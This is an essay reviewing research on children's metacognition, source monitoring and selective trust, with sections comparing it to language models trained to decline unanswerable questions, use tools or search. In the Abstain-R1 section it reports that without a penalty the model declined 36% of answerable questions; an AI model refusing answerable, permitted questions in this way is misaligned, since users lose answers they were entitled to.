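*Developing a Reflective Mind* reviews evidence that infants can estimate confidence and notice errors before they can talk, which is too early for them to have learned these abilities from conversation. Heyes and her colleagues can fairly reply that these abilities are implicit, whereas their account concerns explicit ones. But this reply makes their account harder to test, because they could classify almost any early success as implicit.

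The order in which abilities appear may be a bigger problem. Symeonidou, Doherty and Ross found that monitoring emerged before theory of mind, the ability to reason about what other people think and believe, and predicted it. If children learned about their own minds by first understanding other people's, we might expect theory of mind to come first. Leckey and colleagues think their results fit a view in which the two abilities come from separate systems, although their three-year-olds as a group showed no reliable monitoring of memory. Still, a toddler who doesn't understand that other people can have false beliefs could learn to say "not sure" when she hesitates.

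*Conversation and the evolution of metacognition* proposes a less demanding role for talk. People in conversation have to notice when they haven't understood and signal it, for instance with "Huh?" The abilities this requires could have spread through genes, cultural learning or, more likely, both. Conversation could then be a major reason humans have explicit monitoring, even if a child doesn't learn most of it from what adults say to her.

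### Training a model to say what is missing

Whatever its effect on monitoring, asking for help gives a child more than ordinary correction does. She chooses the question when she is in doubt, and the answer addresses what she wanted to know. The adult may also name the doubt by saying something like "You're not sure, are you?"

In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) trained a small model to do part of this, using clear questions that lack the information needed to answer them. In one example, the model has to find the value of *x*² + *y* without being told what *y* is. A good response declines to answer and explains that *y* is not defined.

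The researchers first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on about 4,600 examples, then used reinforcement learning on a mixture of answerable and unanswerable questions. Apart from a point for correct formatting, the rewards were:

| Response | Answerable question | Unanswerable question |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 1 | – |
| Wrong answer | 0 | 0 |
| "I don't know," without a correct explanation | −1 | 0.3 |
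| "I don't know," correctly explaining what is missing | – | 1 |

A second model judged whether each explanation matched a reference. The next table compares the original model, the model after fine-tuning alone, and two versions also trained with reinforcement learning.

| | Original | Fine-tuned only | No reward for explaining | Full reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable: declined | 9% | 52% | 65% | 68% |
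| Unanswerable: declined and explained correctly | 1% | 37% | 50% | 55% |
| Answerable: right | 49% | 55% | 56% | 57% |
| Answerable: declined | 19% | 17% | 17% | 20% |

Training greatly improved the model's responses to unanswerable questions and also raised its accuracy on answerable ones. But the reward for explaining what was missing added only about five percentage points. With no training, putting five worked examples in the prompt raised the original model's rate of correct explanations to 44%. Evidently, the model could already identify many of the gaps and mainly had to learn to mention them.

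As in Rohwer and colleagues' two-toy game, these questions leave out information needed for the answer. They don't test whether the model knows something that it could have known. In fact, the reward discourages it from admitting that kind of ignorance. Suppose the model has no chance of solving a problem, and thinks there is a probability *u* that the problem is unanswerable. A guess earns 0. Saying "I don't know," with a perfect explanation in case something is missing, earns on average:

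*u* × 1 − (1 − *u*) × 1 = 2*u* − 1

This is above zero only if *u* is above 50%. A model that is sure a question has an answer, but has no idea what it is, should therefore guess. Liang and colleagues included the penalty because, without it, the model declined 36% of the answerable questions.

The model also gets no reply, because the exchange ends once it has explained what it needs. A child who asks what *y* is can hear the answer and finish the problem. The training therefore rewards a well-chosen request but not using the answer.

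### Do models get help where they are weak?

*MIRROR* (Wang, 2026) tested whether 16 models use what they know about their own abilities. The models were mostly open-weight ones such as Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-R1, and all are well behind the current frontier. Wang measured each model's accuracy in eight subject areas and called an area weak if the model scored below its own median. The models then did tasks that combined two areas, and could work alone, use a tool or pass the work to someone else.

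The main measure was how often a model carried on alone in a weak area and got the answer wrong.

| Condition | Wrong while working alone in a weak area |
|---|---|
| No extra information | 60% |
| Shown its own scores | 61% |
| Shown its scores and told how to act on them | 51% |
| An outside program decided when to pass work on | 14% |

Showing a model its scores had no effect, but telling it how to use them helped somewhat, much as a demonstration had helped the infants in Goupil and colleagues' study.

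Wang concludes that models have more information about their limits than they use, so developers should rely on outside controls. But the evidence that models have much of this information is fairly weak. Their average Brier score was 0.315, which is worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by always reporting 50% confidence. Poor monitoring could therefore explain some of the failures that Wang attributes to poor control.

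The outside program's success also looks larger than it is, because every task it handed off counted as not failing. The model would have failed about 61% of those tasks alone, close to its 60% failure rate in weak areas. The program seems to have handed off work from weak areas without identifying which tasks there the model was likely to fail. When Wang counted the answers from an actual source of help, which was right about half the time, overall success rose from 37% to 48%. This useful gain is much smaller than the fall in failures from 60% to 14% suggests.

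Those results concern information in a prompt, and training may work better. Wang cites an experiment by Schmied and colleagues in which reinforcement learning narrowed the gap between what models know and what they do.

### Searching only when unsure

A model that can use a search engine is in some ways more like a child asking for help, because it writes its own query and can use the result in its answer. Liang and colleagues mention Search-R1 among the systems that learn to search through reinforcement learning, and note that most reinforcement learning for reasoning mainly rewards correct answers.

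If only the final answer counts, a model has no reason to search selectively. Suppose it would be right with probability *p* on its own and 90% of the time after a search. If searching is free, it should search whenever *p* is below 90%. If each search costs 0.1 points, searching is better only when:

0.9 − 0.1 > *p*

The model should then search when its chance of being right without searching is below 80%. Penalizing searches therefore gives it a reason to estimate that chance, but it may not learn to do so for each question, just as Bottman and Oblomkov's arithmetic models mostly didn't. Asking for help has drawbacks for children too, since an adult may be busy or lose patience.

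An adult who sees a child hesitate can name the feeling for the child. Search results usually give a model no such information about its uncertainty, because a search engine returns the same pages whether the model was nearly certain or guessing. Developers can add this information by attaching confidence targets to the model's own answers.

A child can also remember what she learned by asking, and may recognise the same gap next time. A model can use a search result or a person's reply for the rest of the conversation, but its weights usually stay the same. Unless developers later train the model on the exchange or give it a record, it will start the next conversation with the same gap.

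## How do children learn where their knowledge came from?

Children learn where their knowledge came from mainly by getting better at working it out. Three-year-olds often can't say how they found something out seconds earlier. Four- and five-year-olds do much better, but still struggle to recognise that they know something because someone told them. Adults can help by asking about sources before other questions, or by naming the source during the event, but the benefits have been uneven.

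### Inferring the source from the memory

People work out where a memory came from much as they judge whether an answer is right, by relying on signs that usually accompany a particular source. Marcia Johnson, Shahin Hashtroudi and Stephen Lindsay developed this account, the source-monitoring framework, in the 1993 article *Source Monitoring*. A memory of something seen usually includes colours, textures and surroundings. A memory of something imagined has fewer of these details but may include traces of the thinking that produced it, such as the effort of picturing a scene.

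Many of these judgments are quick and go unnoticed, but others take some reasoning. For example, someone who clearly remembers talking to a person she has never met can conclude that she imagined the conversation.

If this account is right, people should confuse sources most often when the memories are alike. *Before Misinformation is Encountered* (Thierry, Spence and Memon, 2001) describes two studies that support this. In one, four-year-olds mixed up what two women had said more often than older children and adults did, but they did as well as adults when the speakers were a man and a woman. In the other, an experimenter ate a sandwich in front of the participants and a Rice Krispie cake in a video. When asked questions such as whether she had eaten the cake in real life, ten-year-olds did as well as adults, but four-year-olds gave more wrong answers.

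Johnson and her colleagues assumed that people understand how seeing or hearing something leads to knowing it. Haigh and Robinson (2007) point out in *What Children Know About the Source of their Knowledge* that young children may not understand this yet, which would be a more basic problem. A child could remember looking into a box without realising that this is why she knows what is in it.

### "How do you know?"

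Alison Gopnik and Peter Graf (1988) and Daniela O'Neill and Gopnik (1991) gave preschoolers a seemingly easy memory test. Each child found out what was hidden by seeing it, feeling it or being told by an adult, and the experimenter then asked how the child knew. According to Matsui et al. (2006), the three-year-olds in O'Neill and Gopnik's study could identify an object in a tunnel but generally couldn't explain how they had identified it.

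Both studies offered children a choice of answers, so some could have succeeded by guessing. O'Neill and Chong (2001), in *Preschool Children's Difficulty Understanding the Types of Information*, made guessing harder by asking an open question. They had 20 three-year-olds and 20 four-year-olds explore five things, each with a different sense. For example, the children looked into a deep paper bag to see a ball's colour, dipped their fingers into a toy pool of icy water, and sniffed a bottle of bath oil. After each one, the experimenter asked how they had found out what they learned, such as that the oil smelled of strawberry.

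Four-year-olds answered correctly in words 57% of the time and three-year-olds 37%. Many children answered by repeating the action, such as taking another sip of water. Counting these responses as correct raised the figures to 82% for four-year-olds and 47% for three-year-olds. Even by this count, six of the three-year-olds never answered correctly.

O'Neill and Chong also showed the children a Mr. Potato Head doll with removable eyes, ears, nose, mouth and hands, and asked which part he would need to find out the same things. The children could answer by pointing, but three-year-olds still did worse than four-year-olds, so finding the words can't be their only difficulty.

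Three-year-olds seem to be better at identifying how they learned something when they have seen it than when someone has told them about it. *Young Children's Reports of When Events Occurred* (Tang, Dickey and Samuelsen, 2016) cites an experiment in which children aged two and a half could remember whether they or the experimenter had put an item in a model farm. Children may find it fairly easy to remember who did something, but much harder to explain what gave them a belief.

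### "I've always known that"

A child who doesn't notice that she has learned something has little reason to wonder where it came from. Taylor et al. (1994), in *Children's Understanding of Knowledge Acquisition*, taught four- and five-year-olds new facts, such as that a tiger's stripes help it hide, then asked the children whether they had learned each fact that day or known it for a long time. Most said they had known it for a long time, and they tended to say other children would know it too.

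When researchers taught children new colour words, five-year-olds said they hadn't known the new words before the session but had always known the familiar ones. Four-year-olds failed to make this distinction in one experiment, but did better in another where the teaching was more obvious.

About 90% of the children correctly said that they had received a sticker that day, so Taylor and her colleagues thought the children had particular trouble noticing new knowledge. But a child can see a new sticker in her hand, unlike a new fact. Tang and colleagues therefore compared learning facts with a more similar activity, colouring. Children learned that imaginary animals called grambees eat grass, then coloured in a picture of one. A week later they did the same with a different animal. They were no better at saying when they had coloured the pictures than when they had learned the facts.

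The wording of the question also matters. In an earlier study, children aged four to six were right 44% of the time when asked whether they had known a newly learned fact the day before, but 81% of the time when asked which of two things they had known longer. The first question was yes-or-no, while the second offered a choice between two answers, which young children often find easier. Tang and colleagues therefore later used a choice for both questions.

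In the first experiment, children scored 1.00 out of 2, the same as guessing, when asked which of two things they had learned "before today." They scored 1.53 when asked which they had learned "a longer time ago." Children also did better with the "longer time ago" wording in a second experiment, by 1.25 to 0.87, when the researchers combined learning with the other activities. The experiments had only 26 and 29 children, but the difference makes sense because a child can answer the "longer time ago" question by choosing the fainter memory, while the "before today" question also requires her to place the memory on a particular day.

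However, children don't always manage the easier comparison. A summary of Taylor's research grant on Grantome reports that four- and five-year-olds who had learned the colour name "chartreuse" a minute earlier had trouble saying whether they had known "chartreuse" or "green" longer.

Children may also lose track of where they learned a single odd fact from a stranger more easily than where they learned something from a proper lesson. In *I Remember When You Taught Me That!*, Bemis, Leichtman and Pillemer (2013) gave 60 four- and five-year-olds two lively lessons, several days apart. Two or three days after the lessons, they asked the children factual questions and whether they remembered the moment they had learned each answer. Tang and colleagues report that the children described such a memory in 28% of their responses, and 73% of the children did so at least once.

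Forgetting the source of a fact is a normal part of learning, so the first figure is less surprising than it sounds. Few adults remember how they found out that Paris is the capital of France. The children in Bemis and colleagues' study could often connect a fact with a lesson, but not consistently. Those who recalled more about the lessons also answered more of the factual questions correctly, so the difference between children may partly reflect how well they remembered the lessons in general.

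### Using a source without being able to name it

Children who can't say where a belief came from may still take its source into account when deciding what to believe. *Children's Suggestibility in Relation to Their Understanding about Sources of Knowledge* (Robinson and Whitcombe, 2003) tested this with 54 children aged three and a half to five and a half. A puppet secretly put one of two toys into a tunnel. The toys differed only in colour, like a red and a blue ladybird, or only in feel, like a hard and a soft snowman. The child looked at the hidden toy while the experimenter felt it, or felt it while the experimenter looked, so only one of them could tell which toy it was.

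The child said which toy she thought it was, and the experimenter always disagreed. The puppet then asked the child which toy it really was. After she had decided, the puppet asked whether she knew because she had seen or felt the toy herself, or because the experimenter had said so.

The children also watched videos in which one adult looked into a box, another felt inside, and the two disagreed about what it contained. The children had to say what was in the box and then whether the adult they believed had looked or felt. A child who guessed would be right about 50% of the time on every question.

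| | Younger children (average 4¼) | Older children (average 5¼) |
|---|---|---|
| Tunnel: chose what the better-informed person said | 83% | 96% |
| Tunnel: said correctly how they knew | 58% | 75% |
| Video: believed the better-informed adult | 56% | 71% |
| Video: said correctly whether that adult had looked or felt | 82% | 84% |

In the tunnel game, the younger children nearly always believed the right person but did no better than chance when they had to say how they knew. When they got the source wrong, they tended to claim they had seen or felt the answer themselves.

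Children's uncertainty about their own guesses can't fully explain why they followed the experimenter, because they followed her less often when she too lacked the information to identify the toy. Robinson and Whitcombe tested this with trials in which both players looked at a toy that they could identify only by touch, or felt one that they could identify only by sight. Children accepted the experimenter's suggestion on an average of 0.91 out of 2 of these trials, compared with 1.65 out of 2 when she was well informed.

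Children's own doubt may still have helped them, because the same children did much worse at choosing between two adults in a video, where they had no doubt of their own to draw on. Those who had already played the tunnel game scored 2.8 out of 4 on the videos, compared with 2.2 for those who hadn't. Trying both looking and feeling themselves may have made it easier to judge what the adults could learn from each.

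The children could have correctly said whether the adult in the video had looked or felt just by remembering that he put his hand in the box, without understanding that his belief came from doing so. Haigh and Robinson used the tunnel game to separate remembering an event from understanding that it produced a belief. In one experiment, 30 children aged three and a half to nearly five had to say who had been right about the toy and what that person had said. They answered correctly on an average of 3.07 out of 4 trials, but correctly explained how they knew which toy it was on only 1.63. In another experiment, children were better at saying who had looked and who had felt than at saying how they knew.

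These results are hard to explain with fuzzy-trace theory, the main alternative Haigh and Robinson considered to the source-monitoring framework. In that theory, the source is part of a detailed record of the event, which can fade while the general meaning remains. A child who has forgotten the source should therefore also have forgotten who did what. But the children remembered who did what and failed to infer the source of their knowledge from it.

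The children may have misunderstood the question "How do you know?" Haigh and Robinson argue against this because children answered better when they had found out by seeing or feeling (1.61 out of 2 in one experiment) than when the experimenter had told them (1.19). But a child who favoured the answer "because I saw it" would show the same pattern without understanding the question any better. That answer wasn't entirely wrong even when the experimenter had told her, since she had looked at or felt the toy before believing the experimenter. The trouble three-year-olds had with the Mr. Potato Head doll is better evidence that the difficulty goes beyond this one question.

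Haigh and Robinson suggest that children might find it hard to recognise when they learned something by being told, because speech can convey anything and can also be wrong. Looking reliably reveals colour, and touching reveals whether something is hard or soft, so a child can learn a simple rule for each.

They then tested whether children kept track of the source in practice. After 59 children had accepted the experimenter's word about a toy, he told some of them that he wasn't sure he had looked or felt properly. For the others, a puppet said it wasn't sure which toy was inside. The experimenter then asked whether the toy inside could be the other one. Children ruled this out on an average of 0.45 out of 2 trials when the experimenter had expressed doubt, and 1.27 out of 2 when the puppet had.

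The children who couldn't say that the experimenter had told them responded much like those who could. With only 59 children, the study could have missed a modest difference. But in an earlier version of the game, 81% of children stuck to their answer on both trials when they had felt the toy themselves, compared with 40% when they had relied on the experimenter. They behaved as if they knew which beliefs depended on him. Similarly, the toddlers in Dautriche and colleagues' study became less committed to words they had learned from an unreliable woman.

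### Asking about sources at recall

Confusing sources can have serious consequences when a child is a witness. If an interviewer mentions something that never happened, the child may later report having seen it. Suggestibility is psychologists' term for a readiness to accept such false information.

Thierry and colleagues tested whether asking children about sources makes them less suggestible. A performer called Mrs. Science did three experiments in front of the children and three more on video. Afterwards, half the children said whether each thing had happened in real life, on TV or not at all, while the others said only whether it had happened. Another experimenter then asked everyone to describe the two shows and answer some misleading questions. One question was how big the fish were that Mrs. Science had picked up with her red magnet, although the fish and the magnet came from different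 shows.

The source questions helped three- and four-year-olds. When they described the shows, 88% of what they reported was right, compared with 67% for children who hadn't answered source questions. The children who had answered them also accepted fewer false details in the misleading questions, but they didn't correct more of those details.

Five- and six-year-olds did equally well in both groups, perhaps because describing each show separately had already made them think about the source. When the researchers skipped this step with another 38 children of the same age, the source questions did help. Children who answered them corrected 58% of the false details, compared with 37% for the others.

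Nobody told the children whether their answers about sources were right, so the questions didn't teach them anything new but seem to have made them use information they already had. Three- and four-year-olds were about as good as five- and six-year-olds at sorting what they remembered into real life and TV, but the older children were more likely to do it without a prompt. When the experimenter asked only whether something had happened, 53% of the older children sometimes added where they had seen it, compared with 25% of the younger ones. Earhart and Roberts's experiment with sorting boxes also suggests that younger children rely more on prompts, since having both boxes in view helped them most.

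### Training children to check the source

Thierry and Spence went further and gave children feedback. In *Source-Monitoring Training Facilitates Preschoolers' Eyewitness Memory Performance* (2002), 36 three- and four-year-olds saw Mrs. Science live and on video. Three or four days later, they watched a puppet called Billy in a live show and a similar one on video. The researchers trained the children on Billy's shows and then tested them on Mrs. Science.

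Sixteen children had source training. The experimenter asked, for example, whether Billy had crowned himself king, and whether this had happened in real life or on TV. She praised right answers and corrected wrong ones. She then asked a question that might be a trick, such as whether Billy had crowned himself on TV when he had really done it in real life. The child had to say whether it was a trick and explain why. The other 20 children practised spotting trick questions that had nothing to do with the source, such as whether Billy had crowned himself queen. Most children in both groups learned to spot the kind of trick they practised after one practice question.

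The experimenters then asked about Mrs. Science. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Type of question | Source training | Other training |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no, such as whether she caught fish in real life | 68% | 41% |
| Open and fair, such as what she poured into the bottles | 84% | 57% |
| Open but misleading, such as what happened when she dropped a spoon into a glass, when the spoon came from the other show | 25% | 27% |

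On the fair open questions, the trained children did better mainly because they confused the two shows less often. They gave a detail from the wrong show in 5% of their answers, compared with 26% for the other group. The two groups had remembered Mrs. Science's shows equally well before the training, and they recognised her experiments equally well afterwards.

The training had no effect on children's answers to the misleading open questions, which resemble the suggestive questions that worry people who interview child witnesses. Asking whether Mrs. Science caught fish in real life draws attention to the source, but asking what happened when she dropped the spoon treats the false detail as fact. The child then has to notice the error herself and contradict an adult.

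Just telling children the source seems less effective. Thierry and Spence describe a study by Leichtman and colleagues in which an interviewer reminded three- and four-year-olds how they had learned about a toy and had them repeat it. The reminded children did no better than children who got no reminder. Thierry and Spence's training made children practise working out the source and using it to reject false claims, which the reminded children didn't have to do.

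### Naming the source as it happens

Children can't work out a source from a memory that contains no trace of it, so strengthening that trace when the memory forms might help. Young children often recognise an object and a place separately but have trouble remembering that the two went together. *Binding an Event to Its Source at Encoding Improves Children's Source Monitoring* (Roberts, Evans and Duncanson, 2016) tested two ways of helping them.

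In their first study, 86 children aged three to eight dressed up as pirates for photographs on two days. The photographer dressed as a cowgirl on one day and as a doctor on the other, and 21 details changed between the sessions, such as the badge each child wore. For some children, the photographer pointed out each detail and said it would be different next time. Others were told only to watch carefully, or heard the details without any special instruction. About a week after the first session, an interviewer asked 21 questions about one of the days, such as the colour of the badge on the day the photographer was a cowgirl.

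The younger group averaged just under five years old and the older group just under seven. The table shows how many of the 21 answers, on average, were right and how many gave the detail from the wrong day.

| | Younger: right | Younger: wrong day | Older: right | Older: wrong day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No special instruction | 8.3 | 2.7 | 11.9 | 2.9 |
| Told to watch carefully | 10.4 | 3.4 | 10.2 | 2.6 |
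| Differences pointed out | 9.2 | 2.4 | 9.1 | 3.8 |

Pointing out differences didn't improve accuracy overall. Among children who were told about the differences, the older ones gave details from the wrong day more often than the younger ones, the opposite of the usual pattern. Roberts and colleagues suggest that the older children remembered both badges well but not which belonged to which day. That is plausible, but only 24 children were told about the differences, so chance may have contributed.

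The second study involved 94 children in three age groups. For one group, the photographer also connected each detail to its source, much as a developer might attach a web address to a training document. For example, she told children to remember that they had worn the flag badge on the day she was a cowgirl. Another group heard about the details without these reminders.

| Age | Right: no reminders | Right: source named | Wrong day: no reminders | Wrong day: source named |
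|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3–4 | 4.0 | 5.2 | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| 5–6 | 9.0 | 11.6 | 4.0 | 2.9 |
| 7–8 | 12.1 | 13.5 | 3.1 | 1.9 |

Across all ages, naming the source raised the number of right answers from 8.3 to 10.1. Children also made up fewer details that belonged to neither day. Wrong-day answers fell from 3.0 to 2.4, but this was weaker evidence of better source monitoring, because a difference that large could fairly easily arise by chance (p = 0.08).

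Roberts and colleagues conclude that the reminders helped even the youngest children, but these children may have remembered more without getting better at telling the two days apart. Among the details they gave from either day, the share from the right day rose only from 67% to 70%. It rose from 69% to 80% among five- and six-year-olds, and from 80% to 88% among seven- and eight-year-olds. With about 15 children in each group, the study didn't find a reliable difference between ages. If the difference is real, naming the source may help most once children can already make some use of it.

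### How far do the benefits spread?

Thierry and Spence's training came days after the children had seen Mrs. Science, so it can't have changed what they noticed during her shows and must have helped when they answered questions. Roberts and colleagues got their improvement without any practice before the interview. Help during the event and help during questioning can therefore both work, but neither study completely separates them, because Mrs. Science had introduced her shows to every child as "real life" or "TV," and the interviewer in the pirate study mentioned the photographer's costume when asking about each detail. A label given during the event might do little for a child who never thinks of it later, and even a good question can't restore a source that she never stored.

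Thierry and Spence's training carried over to a different pair of shows and to open questions that the children hadn't practised. But the children still had to tell real life from TV, and they took the test immediately after the training. The study doesn't show whether the training would have helped them the following week, or with a harder distinction, such as between what they saw and what a friend told them.

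Later attempts to train children aged four to eight had weaker results. In one experiment, training helped only the older children, and only when the interview came a day or two after the event rather than eight to ten days after it. In another, the children went through several similar events and then had to say what happened in one of them. Training didn't make their answers about sources more accurate, but the older children got better at noticing when they couldn't identify the source, and were more likely to say "I don't know" instead of confusing one event with another.

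## How do children decide whom to believe?

Children decide whom to believe partly by noticing who has been right before, and they do this more consistently from about age four. Familiarity and friendliness matter too, especially to three-year-olds, who may keep believing a single speaker even after she has misled them. Studies of preschoolers have mostly found no link between how well children judge their own knowledge and how well they choose informants, though one might be expected, since a child can catch a speaker's mistake only if she already knows the answer.

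### Two people who disagree

In *Trust in Testimony*, Koenig, Clément and Harris (2004) presented children with one accurate and one inaccurate speaker, a design many later researchers have adapted. Three- and four-year-olds who could consistently identify the reliable or unreliable speaker preferred the reliable one's names for new objects. The other children showed no preference.

In the version of the task in *Preschoolers Monitor the Relative Accuracy of Informants* (Pasquini, Corriveau and colleagues, 2007), a child watches a film of two women in different-coloured shirts sitting at a table. A man puts a brush between them and asks each what it is called. One says "brush" and the other says "plate." The child then says what she thinks it is called. After the same procedure with three other familiar objects, the experimenter asks the child which woman was not very good at answering.

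The experimenter then shows an object the child can't name, such as a toilet flapper, and asks her which woman she would like to ask about it. One woman calls it a "fep" and the other a "riff," and the child says which name she thinks is right. Both names are nonsense, so if she keeps siding with the same woman, it is probably because of how that woman named the familiar objects.

Pasquini and colleagues varied how many of the four familiar objects each woman named correctly. They tested 41 children in one experiment and 57 in another. Both experiments included a pair in which one woman named 75% of the objects correctly and the other named none correctly. The table shows how often children chose the more accurate woman when deciding whom to ask and whose name for an object to accept. Guessing would give 50%.

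| Accuracy of the two women | Age 3: asked | Age 3: accepted | Age 4: asked | Age 4: accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% against 0% | 70% | 67% | 84% | 88% |
| 100% against 25% | 65% | 68% | 79% | 80% |
| 75% against 0% (first experiment) | 61% | 50% | 85% | 80% |
| 75% against 0% (second experiment) | 58% | 55% | 72% | 69% |
| 75% against 25% | 49% | 51% | 53% | 62% |

Three-year-olds reliably favoured the more accurate woman only if she had never made a mistake. Four-year-olds accepted her names more often in every pair.

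### Do children count mistakes?

If children trusted anyone who had been right at least once, they would have no basis for choosing between the women who were 100% and 25% accurate. Distrusting anyone who had made a mistake would likewise give them no way to choose between the women who were 75% and 0% accurate. Pasquini and colleagues concluded that three-year-olds distrust anyone who makes a mistake, while four-year-olds keep track of how many mistakes each person makes.

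Four-year-olds could have managed the first experiment without keeping count, by trusting anyone who was always right and distrusting anyone who was always wrong. Neither rule helps when one woman is right 75% of the time and the other 25%, so the researchers added that pair. The four-year-olds accepted the more accurate woman's names 62% of the time, a modest preference, and were no more likely to ask her than the other woman. The evidence that they keep count to decide whom to trust therefore comes mainly from one kind of question, answered by 30 children.

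The children may also have been tracking the proportion of mistakes rather than the number. A parent who talks to a child all day will make more mistakes than a visitor who says three things, so a child who only counted mistakes would trust the visitor more. Pasquini and colleagues suggest a test with three speakers, one right four times out of four, one right four times out of eight, and one wrong four times out of four. Children who count mistakes should trust the last two speakers equally, since each made four, while children who track proportions should prefer the one who was right half the time.

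The three-year-olds' results don't entirely fit the idea that children stop trusting a speaker after one mistake. In the second experiment, the researchers asked twice whether each woman was good at answering. When one woman had made one mistake (75% accuracy) and the other had made three (25%), three-year-olds called the first "good" an average of 1.41 times out of 2 and the second 0.55 times. They could tell which woman was more accurate but didn't use the difference when deciding whose new names to accept. In Nelson and Narens's terms, this looks more like a failure of control than of monitoring, though here the children were monitoring someone else.

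Pasquini and colleagues cite another experiment in which three- and four-year-olds still favoured the accurate speaker a week later. This would be odd if children had thought that a woman who called a brush a plate was only joking.

### When a familiar teacher is wrong

Children usually learn from people they know. Corriveau and Harris (2009), in *Choosing your informant*, showed 61 children aged three to five films of their own teacher and a teacher they didn't know. Each teacher was the familiar one for some of the children, so a preference for the familiar teacher couldn't come from one woman's looks or manner.

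At first, children of all ages preferred to ask their own teacher about new objects and to accept her answers. They then watched the two teachers name four familiar objects. For about half the children, their own teacher got every name right and the other teacher got every name wrong. For the rest, the roles were reversed. The table shows how often children accepted their own teacher's answers about new objects before and after watching the naming.

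| Age | Own teacher was right: before | After | Own teacher was wrong: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 64% | 61% | 66% | 57% |
| 4 | 63% | 93% | 68% | 52% |
| 5 | 71% | 88% | 79% | 15% |

Each group had only 10 or 11 children, but the difference between ages was very large. Three-year-olds barely reacted to their teacher's mistakes, while five-year-olds switched almost completely to the stranger.

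The three-year-olds noticed the mistakes, and they always named the familiar objects correctly themselves. When an experimenter asked right afterwards how good each teacher had been and which was better, children whose own teacher had been wrong answered correctly 67% of the time. After four more objects, this fell to 27%, because many now said their teacher had done well. Corriveau and Harris suggest that children misremembered what didn't fit their existing view of their teacher. Children were also somewhat more likely to say that their own teacher had only been pretending, whereas they usually said that the unfamiliar teacher didn't know the names.

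The five-year-olds may not have been more sensible. If a child has heard a teacher name things correctly 1,000 times and then get four wrong, the teacher has still been right 99.6% of the time. A child who considered that whole record should hardly change her mind. But calling a brush a plate is such a strange mistake for an adult that the five-year-olds may have concluded that something had changed, or that their teacher was unreliable in this game. The experiment didn't test whether they still trusted her in class the next day.

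Corriveau and Harris doubt that children initially preferred their teacher because they had tracked her accuracy, since three-year-olds preferred her but ignored new evidence about accuracy. They think the preference came mainly from repeated pleasant contact. In related research they describe, children who had an avoidant relationship with their mother at 14 months didn't favour her over a stranger when they were about four or five, despite years of hearing her talk. Children with other kinds of attachment did favour their mothers.

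### Knowledge against niceness

Tong, Wang and Danovitch (2020) combined 88 experiments from 51 studies in three meta-analyses covering children aged three to six. Children showed medium-to-large preferences for more knowledgeable informants and for informants with good social qualities, such as being nice. Some experiments made children choose between someone knowledgeable but unpleasant and someone pleasant but less knowledgeable. Children aged four and older reliably preferred the knowledgeable person, but three-year-olds did not.

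This shift has exceptions. *Selective Trust in Preschoolers*, a review of 45 studies, describes an experiment by Bascandziev and Harris with 132 four- and five-year-olds. When one informant was more accurate and the other more attractive, the children preferred the more attractive one. In another experiment, by Taylor, children put accuracy ahead of gender, and favoured informants of their own gender only when both had been equally accurate. Children may find attractiveness harder to ignore than some other irrelevant qualities, or the attractiveness result may not hold up in a larger sample.

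*How Children Learn From Others*, a different analysis by Sobel and Finiasz, covered 63 papers and 6,525 children. Even the youngest groups were selective about whose words they learned, but children came to understand more gradually that competence makes someone a good source. This fits the three-year-olds who could say which woman was better but didn't act on it.

Selectivity also depends on how researchers test it. Baer and colleagues showed children two contestants who both copied shapes inaccurately. One drew them slightly too large or too small, and the other got the size badly wrong. The children said who had won, whom they would ask for help, and which of two new drawings was probably closer to a shape they couldn't see. The table shows how often children chose the better contestant in the four experiments combined.

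| Age | Picked as winner | Asked for help | Accepted new drawing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 49% | 51% | 46% |
| 5 | 62% | 59% | 50% |
| 6 | 77% | 68% | 58% |
| 7 | 88% | 80% | 59% |

In the first three experiments, no age group accepted the better contestant's new drawing more often than chance. Baer and colleagues reworded the question for the last experiment, and six- and seven-year-olds then succeeded.

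This result partly fails to replicate earlier research, in which children trusted the person who made smaller errors. But the question about the unseen shape may have confused the children. Choosing between a small error and a large one is also harder than choosing between "brush" and "plate." It is probably closer to everyday life too, since many adults misjudge a distance or a date but few misname a brush.

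### Readiness to believe a single speaker

A child who has to choose between two speakers may prefer the more reliable one even if she is inclined to believe both. The two-informant task can't reveal this, because it doesn't test whether she would reject a claim that nobody contradicted.

Jaswal and colleagues (2010) tested three-year-olds with an adult who repeatedly misled them about where a sticker was. She told some children that it was in a place that was actually empty, and for others she marked the empty place with an arrow. All the children looked in the wrong place at first. Those who saw the arrow soon learned to look in the other place, but those who heard the false claim kept believing it. This suggests that the children had particular trouble doubting speech. In a second experiment, a speaker the children could see misled them more than one they could only hear.

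*Preschoolers show less trust in physically disabled or obese informants* cites more encouraging research, in which a single experience of an adult being unreliable was enough to overcome young children's initial readiness to believe her. The tasks differ in several ways, so it is unclear why the sticker game was so much harder.

Even very young children will reject a claim that contradicts something they know. *Children's Selective Learning from Others* (Nurmsoo, Robinson and Butterfill, 2010) describes an experiment in which an adult looked at familiar pictures and named them wrongly, and 94% of the 16-month-olds responded with the correct name. The children in the sticker game had no such knowledge, so they could doubt the adult only by remembering that her earlier claims had been false and expecting the next one to be false too.

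Believing people by default may be a good policy for a three-year-old, since most of what adults tell her is true and she can check little of it herself. It works badly when someone sets out to mislead her, as in the sticker game, or is sincerely mistaken.

### Could a simpler process explain selective trust?

Children might trust selectively without judging what another person knows, even though their behavior looks like such a judgment. Cecilia Heyes has suggested that they just learn to pay more attention to a speaker whose words match what they see than to one who keeps saying things that don't fit. This extra attention then makes them more likely to remember new words from the accurate speaker.

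Schütte, Mani and Behne tested this in *Retrospective inferences in selective trust* by reversing the usual order. Forty-two five-year-olds watched two women point to different objects, each claiming that hers was "the Mido." The children found out only afterwards that one woman named familiar things correctly and the other called a baby a car and an apple a house. They had already heard the new word from both women by then, so paying more attention to the accurate one couldn't have affected how well they learned it.

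Twenty-nine of the 42 children (69%) then chose the accurate woman's object. Thirty-one did so when the objects appeared in a different arrangement without the women. The children had spent an average of 28 seconds looking at each woman while she named familiar things, so looking longer at one woman doesn't explain the correct choices.

When the experimenter asked for reasons, 16 of the 29 children who chose the accurate woman's object mentioned how well the women had named things. Schütte and colleagues take this as evidence that children reason explicitly about competence. This is suggestive, but the children gave their reasons after choosing. A child who picked that object by luck could have looked for a justification afterwards and found a good one, which was not available to children who picked the other object.

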